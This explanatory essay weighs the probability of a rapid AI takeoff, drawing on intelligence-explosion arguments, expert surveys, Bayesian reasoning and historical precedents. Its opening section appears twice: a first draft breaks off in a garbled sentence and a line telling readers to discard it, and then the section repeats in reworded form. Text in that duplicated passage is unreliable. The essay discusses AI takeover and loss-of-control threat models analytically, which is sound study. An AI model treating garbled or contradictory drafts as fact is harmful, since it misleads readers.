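# The Probability of Rapid AI Takeoff and the Weight of Developers' Safety Assurances

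## What does a probability of rapid takeoff refer to?

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A rapid takeoff lasts about a year or less. Researchers disagree about whether a takeoff will happen and how long it would last. The length matters because people need time to notice a fault in a powerful system and agree on a remedy, and a takeoff of a few months would leave them little time.

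This possibility raises three problems. First, outsiders, such as governments and the public, have to estimate how likely a rapid takeoff is. Second, they have to judge how much to trust the safety assurances of developers, the companies and research groups that build AI systems. These assurances are statements that a system poses little or no risk of serious harm. Third, someone has to decide what to permit, often based on a claim that catastrophe is very improbable. The problems are connected because a developer usually has the best evidence about its own system and also profits from that system. Outsiders therefore base their estimates partly on assurances they cannot fully check, and an error in either the estimate or the assurances affects the decision.

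### Machines that design better machines

The argument for an abrupt takeoff goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

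Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left one step implicit. The process has to repeat, with each new machine designing a better one. Ord allows that this repetition may produce an explosion, may only multiply the speed of progress, or may fizzle out. If the first generation takes a year to design and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits inside two years. If each takes twice as long, the fifth alone takes sixteen years. Good's premises are consistent with both cases.

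Current writers use "intelligence explosion" to mean a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose 22 authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, set the threshold at years of advances compressed into months or less. Their definition is less demanding than Good's, since the AI needs to be skilled at AI research but not at everything. They concentrate on software because a developer can use an improved program to develop the next one almost at once, whereas new chips take years to manufacture. They identify four frictions that could slow the acceleration: research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes take a fixed time (a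 large training run can last three months or more). They describe the evidence that AI could overcome these frictions as preliminary and mixed.

Sceptics point to the record. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) in full citation, is replaced here.

That last sentence is a drafting error, so please discard the text above. The complete section follows.

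## What does a probability of rapid takeoff refer to?

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A rapid takeoff lasts about a year or less. Researchers disagree about whether a takeoff will happen and how long it would last. The length matters because people need time to notice a fault in a powerful system and agree on a remedy, and a takeoff of a few months would leave them little.

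This possibility raises three problems. Outsiders, such as governments and the public, have to estimate how likely a rapid takeoff is. Developers, the companies and research groups that build AI systems, give assurances that a system poses little or no risk of serious harm, and outsiders have to judge what these safety assurances are worth. Someone then has to decide what to permit, often based on a claim that catastrophe is very improbable. The problems are connected because a developer usually has the best evidence about its own system and also profits from it. Outsiders' estimates therefore rest partly on assurances they cannot fully check, and an error in either the estimate or the assurances affects the decision.

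### Machines that design better machines

The argument for an abrupt takeoff goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966). Good imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

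Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument implicitly requires the process to repeat, with each new machine designing a better one. Ord says this repetition may produce an explosion, only multiply the speed of progress, or fizzle out. For example, if the first generation takes a year to design and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits inside two years. If each takes twice as long, the fifth alone takes sixteen years. Good's premises do not determine which case is real.

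Current writers use the term intelligence explosion for a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, sets the threshold at years of advances compressed into months or less. This definition is less demanding than Good's because the AI needs to be good only at AI research, not at everything. The paper concentrates on software because developers can use an improved program to build the next one almost immediately, whereas new chips take years to manufacture. It identifies four frictions that could slow the acceleration: research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes take a fixed time (a large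 training run can last three months or more). It calls the evidence that AI could overcome these frictions preliminary and mixed.

Sceptics note that, according to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one, and the error rates of AI models have kept falling along established curves. This is some evidence against a rapid takeoff, but less than the sixty years might suggest, because an intelligence explosion needs AI that does a large share of AI research, and no such AI existed for most of that time.

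*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses simulated searches for discoveries to raise a different difficulty. When the remaining discoveries were easy, even an agent that acted at random found them quickly, and superior intelligence sped up the search by a factor of only 1.8. Intelligence gave a large advantage only when there were many possibilities and the results were noisy, and in the physical world those conditions call for slow experiments. A rapid takeoff that depends on new physical technology therefore needs both a large advantage from intelligence and some way to finish the experiments quickly. This is less of an obstacle to a takeoff in software alone, where experiments run on computers, though computing power may still limit them.

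### Measuring the speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to a radically superintelligent machine. He called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, reports that he concluded a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely. Much of his argument depends on a "crossover", the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. The summary's writer doubts the argument, mainly because it requires either explosive growth before the crossover or a crossover that is already close.

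A rapid takeoff, meaning one that lasts a year or less, includes all of Bostrom's fast category and part of his moderate one. A forecaster could therefore give 5% to a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense and 40% to a rapid one without contradiction.

Measuring a takeoff in calendar time also requires a start and an end, and neither is clearly defined. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using world output instead. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19% a year over four years, several times the usual rate for the world economy.

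Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked whether growth has ever accelerated too quickly to count as slow by this standard. He looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The industrial revolution does not qualify. Estimates of output that far back are rough, so the two cases show little more than that the pattern is possible.

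### Fast, discontinuous, surprising or hidden

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, so progress can be very fast without being discontinuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with older technologies. Guns started out worse than crossbows and improved roughly continuously through the arquebus, the musket and the rifle, even though the pace rose steeply during the industrial revolution. Powered flight arrived abruptly, partly because few people were working on it and partly because there are few intermediate steps between a glider and an aeroplane. Nuclear weapons needed several breakthroughs together, since a chain reaction does not start without all of them. AI attracts far too much effort to resemble early flight, so the case for a discontinuity depends on whether general intelligence has a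 threshold like that of a chain reaction.

An intelligence explosion does not require such a jump. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map arguments about AI risk, distinguishes the two and uses the distinction to classify some well-known positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects both. Christiano expects the explosion without a preceding jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but on this account he foresees an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. A forecaster can therefore reject the intelligence explosion and still predict growth that almost anyone would call rapid.

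How surprising progress is depends on the forecaster as well as the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, notes that AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys. It also describes the relation between computing power and model error as remarkably consistent, so the experts changed their forecasts while that trend held. Conversely, engineers who know they are close to a threshold will not be surprised when they cross it.

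Developers use new systems internally before releasing them, so some progress is visible only to the people who make it. Chan and colleagues warn that developers could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. An employee and an outsider may therefore assign very different probabilities to rapid takeoff, even if both reason well from what they know.

### One trajectory under several definitions

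Suppose AI systems match skilled people at most intellectual work, then improve steadily for four years until they are far beyond human ability. Suppose also the rest of the economy produces a constant $100 trillion a year, while the value of AI's work starts at $20 billion a year and grows tenfold every year.

| Years after human level | AI output ($ trillion a year) | World output ($ trillion a year) | Growth over the past year |
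|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 100.02 | – |
| 1 | 0.2 | 100.2 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 102 | 2% |
| 3 | 20 | 120 | 18% |
| 4 | 200 | 300 | 150% |

This takeoff lasts four years, so Bostrom would call it moderate, not fast. By Christiano's test it is fast, because output more than doubles in the fourth year after rising by only a fifth in the previous three. It contains no discontinuity, since AI output grows by the same factor throughout. Someone who followed only economic statistics would be surprised by the fourth year, but someone who had followed AI revenue would have expected it. If the early systems had worked mostly inside a laboratory, outsiders might have dated the start three years late and concluded that the takeoff took one year.

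*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, another forum post, argues that gradual technical progress can appear suddenly in economic output. Whether a takeoff counts as fast depends largely on how quickly AI output grows. Suppose AI output is *A* trillion dollars and grows by a factor *k* each year, while the rest of the economy stays at $100 trillion. World output then doubles over the next year once 100 + *kA* = 2(100 + *A*), or *A* = 100/(*k* − 2). With tenfold growth, that happens when AI output reaches only $12.5 trillion. With threefold growth, it happens at $100 trillion, and world output has grown over the preceding four years from about $101 trillion to $200 trillion, just short of a doubling. A little ordinary growth in the rest of the economy would make that takeoff slow. The writer of a reply to the post, apparently Christiano, also uses threefold growth as the approximate dividing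 line and adds that almost all of his probability of a fast takeoff lay close to it. Near that line, a small change in the assumed growth rate can reclassify a takeoff from slow to fast even though the events are nearly the same.

### Putting a number on a one-off event

A probability of rapid takeoff is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim. It cannot be a frequency, because there are no past takeoffs to count. People often form credences about single events, such as who will win an election. Betting gives the number a meaning, because someone with a credence of 20% should regard 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true.

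Credences must also be consistent with each other. Someone who gives a 50% probability to a takeoff this century, and a 40% probability to it being rapid if it happens, must give 20% to a rapid takeoff this century. Bostrom's question is about the conditional probability, so a reader who compares an answer to it with a forecast for the century may mistake the difference between the two numbers for a disagreement.

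Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a credence. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose one in ten used cars at an auction has flood damage, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. If 60% of the flooded cars and 10% of the others smell musty, the likelihood ratio is 6. A buyer who notices the smell should multiply the prior odds by 6, which gives odds of 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%.

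Suppose instead that the buyer smells nothing and the seller says the car is sound. If 90% of sellers with flooded cars say this, and 95% of sellers with dry ones do, the remark alone lowers the probability of damage only from 10% to about 9.5%. If sellers of flooded cars said it more often than other sellers, the remark would raise the probability. An outsider can weigh a developer's safety assurance in the same way.

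Bayes' rule has no effect on a credence of exactly 0% or 100%. Gizmodo recounts that the Bayesian statistician I. J. Good therefore gave the existence of God a small positive probability, so that evidence could still change his mind.

Checking the quality of someone's credences is harder than forming them. A forecaster is well calibrated if the claims they give 70% come true about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Testing calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and a single event provides little evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid takeoff a probability of 10% and another gives it 20%. If it does not happen, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower forecast is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If it happens, the ratio in favour of the higher forecast is 2. Neither result would show which forecaster had better judgement.

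Good himself made such a forecast. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes his view that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century. No such machine appeared, but if Good's credence was 60%, he gave that outcome a 40% chance, so the miss counts only mildly against him. A long series of similar forecasts would be better evidence, but Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Even an actual takeoff might not settle whose forecast was right, since forecasters who had used different definitions could each claim success from the same four years.

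## What do surveys and individual forecasters say, and how far can they be trusted?

The main surveys of AI researchers have no question about a takeoff of a year or less. The closest question is about the two years after human-level AI. Since a takeoff within one year can't be more likely than one within two, the answers set an upper limit on the probability that the same respondents could consistently give to a rapid takeoff with the same start and end points.

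### Superintelligence within two years

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The survey defined human-level AI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and give the probability that, within two years and within 30 years of its arrival, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

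| Group | Replies | Median, 2 years | Median, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The mean for two years was 19%, almost twice the median, because a minority gave much higher figures. An outsider should use the mean to combine the respondents' probabilities with equal weight, and the median to find the typical opinion.

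The largest group, people who had attended conferences for those who want to build general AI, gave the highest figures. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts and that general AI is a specialised area within the field. The most cited authors gave a lower figure, 5%, but the conference participants had probably thought harder about the question, so it is not obvious whose answer deserves more weight.

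### The intelligence explosion argument

AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports the first, from 2016, which drew 352 responses. The second, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), repeated almost all of the first survey's questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. Each person saw only some of the questions, so only about 300 answered those on an intelligence explosion.

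In one question, respondents read an argument close to Good's: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents then rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct", choosing among five bands. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer fell in the middle band, "about even" (41% to 60%).

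Responses varied widely around that median. In 2016, 12% of respondents called the argument quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. The top three answers add up to half, so the median was at the bottom of the "about even" range. The most common answer was "quite unlikely", meaning a probability of 20% or less.

Two other questions address takeoff speed more directly. Both ask what would follow human-level AI under a more demanding definition, in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years, and an 80% chance within 30 years. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the median was 10% within two years and, in the two later surveys, 60% within 30. Grace and colleagues conclude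 that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave it a substantial probability.

These answers are compatible with the "about even" one, because the argument allows five years and people can call an argument broadly correct without expecting events to follow its timeline. The figures of 10% and 20% are closer to researchers' probability of a rapid takeoff than "about 50%", which answers a different question.

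The fourth survey appeared in September 2026, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. The date by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2042. The article gives no results for the intelligence explosion questions.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

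Readers can learn little about a forecaster's reasoning from a probability on a questionnaire. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process no longer needs people. They asked whether participants expected this and which parts they doubted, but did not request a probability as part of their standard questions.

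Almost all the participants, either 23 or 24, accepted that AI could improve itself in this way. The exact number is unclear because the paper states in one place that all but one acknowledged the possibility and in another that two clearly dismissed it. They agreed only that it was possible, though, and 16 of the transcripts include doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds.

The participants disagreed most about what would hold AI back. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying out experiments, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard. A PhD student pointed out that even people with decades of experience struggle to do this. A researcher at a frontier company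 argued, by contrast, that human time stops limiting progress once models can judge their own answers well enough.

Views also differed by employer. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one frontier company researcher expected the change to be gradual. Some participants attributed the difference to experience, since people inside the companies had watched earlier objections fail. Others attributed it to incentives and selection, because companies have investors to impress, academics risk looking like cranks if they raise the subject, and believers tend to leave universities to join companies. Outsiders should give the companies' researchers extra weight if experience explains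 the difference but not if selection does, and the interviews cannot show which it is.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is weak evidence of what researchers in general think, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found seven of the participants through papers on closely related topics, and recruited ten more through referrals and professional contacts. They do not claim to have found a consensus.

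### Individual forecasters

An individual can define a question more carefully than a short questionnaire allows. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a contributor to LessWrong, interviewed AI experts and asked for the probability that a human-level machine would improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours, within days or within years. His question separates a takeoff over a weekend from one over 23 months, which people could respond to very differently. A question that asks only about two years counts them as the same event. But Kruel chose the experts himself, so their answers are the views of some informed people rather than a measure of opinion in the field.

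Paul Christiano has put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one third. This is much higher than the 10% in the surveys, but it uses his test based on world output, under which a takeoff lasting several years can count as fast. Almost all of that probability was for takeoffs close to the test's line between fast and slow, so a slightly different test could have given a very different number. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This warning is more urgent, but it does not update his probability of a fast takeoff.

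Some forecasters decline to give a figure for takeoff speed. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045, but the author says he does not know how fast self-improvement will go and doubts that anyone else does. Nobody has yet observed how research progresses when there is far more AI talent than computing power to use it, so self-improvement might fizzle out or become extremely fast. Even detailed forecasts can change quickly. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved theirs earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

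### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asked about two events that seem almost identical: when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The table shows when the combined forecasts reached 50%, using figures from Grace and colleagues and Portfolio.

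| Answers collected | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – | more than 60 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Before the question about all occupations, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers individually, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that respondents did not think very carefully. It is hard to see why occupations should take decades longer than tasks if there is an even chance of an intelligence explosion once AI can do every task.

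Forecasts also depend on the format of the answer. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which human-level AI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Answers in the first format put the 50% point 17 years away, and answers in the second put it 34 years away. A similar difference had appeared in 2016, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that it was unclear which format was more accurate. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight, so its headline date depends partly on that choice.

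Estimates of small probabilities may be even more sensitive to how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds for other unlikely events gave much lower estimates, and answers to different wordings differed by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are probably more careful with numbers, but a figure of 10% for a very fast takeoff could still depend heavily on how the question is asked.

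Respondents seem to have chosen these figures loosely. Müller and Bostrom let people answer in steps of one percentage point, yet every group median is a multiple of five. For many people, 10% may mean "unlikely, but I would not rule it out". The median for vastly superhuman AI within two years was also 10% in all three AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2023, even though those surveys counted the two years from a much more capable machine than Müller and Bostrom did. Grace and colleagues call the stability of these answers remarkable. Rounding may explain part of it, because a median of 10% doesn't change until enough people move to the next round number.

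Respondents may also disagree about what a term covers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll described recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. About 26% said this already existed, while 35% thought it was three to 25 years away. The respondents were judging the same existing systems, so much of this disagreement is probably about how much the system must help and how much human involvement the description allows.

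Conditional questions are also hard to interpret because respondents may imagine different machines. When asked to assume that human-level AI exists, a researcher who expects it in 2030 from current methods imagines a different machine from one who expects it in 2100 from methods nobody has invented. The second researcher's answer is weak evidence about a takeoff in the next few years. One remedy is to make the conditions more specific. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) predicted the acceleration and social effects that would follow several hypothetical developments.

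### Who answers, and what a small sample can show

Most people who receive these surveys do not reply. The response rate was 31% for Müller and Bostrom, 15% for AI Impacts in 2023 and 10% in 2024. People who find the subject absurd may be the least likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They therefore pressed 28 non-respondents to reply. Three did, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the mean for their group. Three replies are too few to rule out a bias, but they do not suggest that sceptics had stayed away.

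A check on the 2023 survey found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias by background less likely, but people within each group may still have responded because the subject interested them. Some of the best-informed people are also missing from the surveys. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Interviews with company staff can fill the gap only partly. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former staff in 2026, but it found them mainly through its own contacts and ended up with a disproportionate number of safety researchers, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

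Even a poor sample can refute a claim that experts agree. At least half of those who answered the intelligence explosion question in 2023 gave the argument a probability of 41% or more. The response rate was 15%, so even if everyone who ignored the survey considered the argument worthless, about 7.5% of all invited researchers would give it at least 41%. This refutes the claim that no serious researcher believes the argument. It does not strictly refute the claim that nine in ten reject it, but for that to be true, almost all non-respondents would have to reject it, which is unlikely.

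The same reasoning counts against the claim that experts expect an explosion, since a quarter of the 2016 respondents gave the argument a probability of 20% or less. Grace and colleagues similarly argue that the wide range of answers about extremely bad outcomes from AI shows that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that these outcomes are either certain or implausible. This defence depends only on the spread of opinion being real, and it does not show that the median is a good estimate.

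### Are AI researchers good at forecasting AI?

People who build AI know what current systems can do and which methods have failed, but forecasting also requires them to judge investment, regulation and the pace of other people's work, and to express their uncertainty accurately. Grace and colleagues say their survey respondents have no known skill at forecasting in general, and that experts in other subjects have often forecast poorly.

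The survey results support this caution. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved an average of one year earlier. The expected date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier. If news about AI had caused these larger shifts, it should also have moved the forecasts for specific tasks by more than a year. Researchers seem to have fairly steady expectations about particular achievements and much less steady ones about the distant events that matter for takeoff.

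The combined date for human-level AI has also moved earlier with each new survey, from 2061 to 2060, 2047 and then 2042. On its own, this is weak evidence that researchers consistently underestimate the pace of progress. Each survey had a different set of respondents, and if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would still go in the same direction one time in four.

Superforecasters have the forecasting skill that AI researchers may lack, but they earned their reputation mostly on political questions that resolved quickly. The same commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* doubts that this skill carries over to long-term forecasts of new technology, and notes that the superforecasters' predictions about computing power were very wrong. Short-term forecasts of AI are easier to check, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses predictions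 for a single year. A good record on such questions would show that a forecaster can extend current trends, which a rapid takeoff would break.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. A commenter argued that the institute may well have misreported the answers. Asking experts for a scenario's probability is different from asking them what share of experts will later choose it. Even if 23% is a probability, it is the probability that AI reaches a certain level of capability by 2030, which could happen through a slow takeoff that started early.

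In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies, and that the public expected less than the experts in 71% of forecasts. The panel's apparent underestimate is a good reason to expect capable systems earlier than its median forecast, but a weaker reason to raise the probability of a rapid takeoff, because test scores can climb quickly while research still has to wait for experiments and computing power.

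## Can the history of technology supply a starting probability?

Bayes' rule requires prior odds, and forecasters often take these from history. They find past cases that resemble the new one (a reference class), count how often the event occurred, and start from that rate. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* illustrates the method with homework. A student expects to finish an assignment eight days before the deadline. For the last three assignments, the student planned to finish nine or ten days early but finished one or two days early. The best prediction is that the student will finish this one about one day early, even if the student insists that this time will be different.

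Detailed planning often gives less accurate predictions than this method. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people who made specific plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. The method works well here because there are many past cases, and the new case resembles them as closely as they resemble each other. Takeoff has no such set of precedents, so forecasters have to use less similar cases.

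### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts looked for precedents in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last updated substantially in 2020. The study measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology scored 600 units five years ago and was improving by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at that rate, but only five years have passed, so this is a 95-year jump. The study counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

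The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps across 20 of them. Twelve trends had at least one jump that was both large and robust. Ten events caused these jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun (a German First World War artillery piece), the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

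The rate of 12 trends out of 38, or 32%, is not a fair estimate for a typical technology because of how the trends were selected. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the researchers gathered about 90 suggestions of possible jumps from friends, social media and a public bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then informally chose cases that looked promising and had usable data. AI Impacts therefore treats its rate as a loose upper bound. Four of the ten events were faster ways to get something across the Atlantic, so a different choice of trends could have changed the total considerably.

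The rate also depends on what the forecaster counts. Each trend averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or about a 1% chance per decade, but those jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. A forecaster would therefore start near 1% for the chance that a trend will jump in the next ten years, and near 14% for the chance that one particular advance, such as the step to human-level AI, will arrive in a jump.

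The measured size of even a single jump depends on the assumed trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But the warships in the data had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

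Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump of more than ten years. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system from 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. This is modest evidence against sudden jumps in AI. It has little bearing on an intelligence explosion, because people did the research behind both trends.

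A rapid takeoff requires fast growth but not a jump, so changes in the rate of progress may be a more useful precedent than jumps. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress.

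Some of the jumps were also foreseeable. Aeroplanes got faster year by year, but they could not set a transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. AI could follow a similar path if its research skills improved steadily but made little difference until it could finish whole projects without help. An outsider who tracked those skills would have some warning.

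### Economic growth or human evolution?

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about which precedents matter, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Neither figure is a probability of rapid takeoff, because Hanson thought very fast growth quite likely but expected it to spread across the whole economy.

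Hanson set out his argument from growth in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming population about every 900. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Growth sped up roughly 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson says a week to a month, which is shorter than his own factors imply.) If the change were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth.

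This forecast depends mainly on two cases. Hanson suggests two earlier transitions, including the arrival of animal brains, but calls them very speculative. He also puts the chance that the pattern will not continue at between a quarter and a half.

He preferred economic growth as a guide because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing its concepts on other systems that grow by accumulating knowledge. According to that research, progress comes mostly from many small improvements by a large community of builders and users, which makes it hard for one team to pull far ahead. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart's team built tools to help it build better tools, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start on a technology unusually suited to improving itself, yet it lost most of its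 funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left the human brain, the most important part of the process, unchanged. Throughout history, inventions have made further inventions easier, but brains of much the same design have done the inventing. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the inventor as well. He argued that a trend is a poor guide once its cause changes. The pace at which computer chips improved depended partly on how fast human engineers think, so nobody should expect the same pace from engineers who think a million times faster. He claimed only that progress would speed up, and declined to say by how much.

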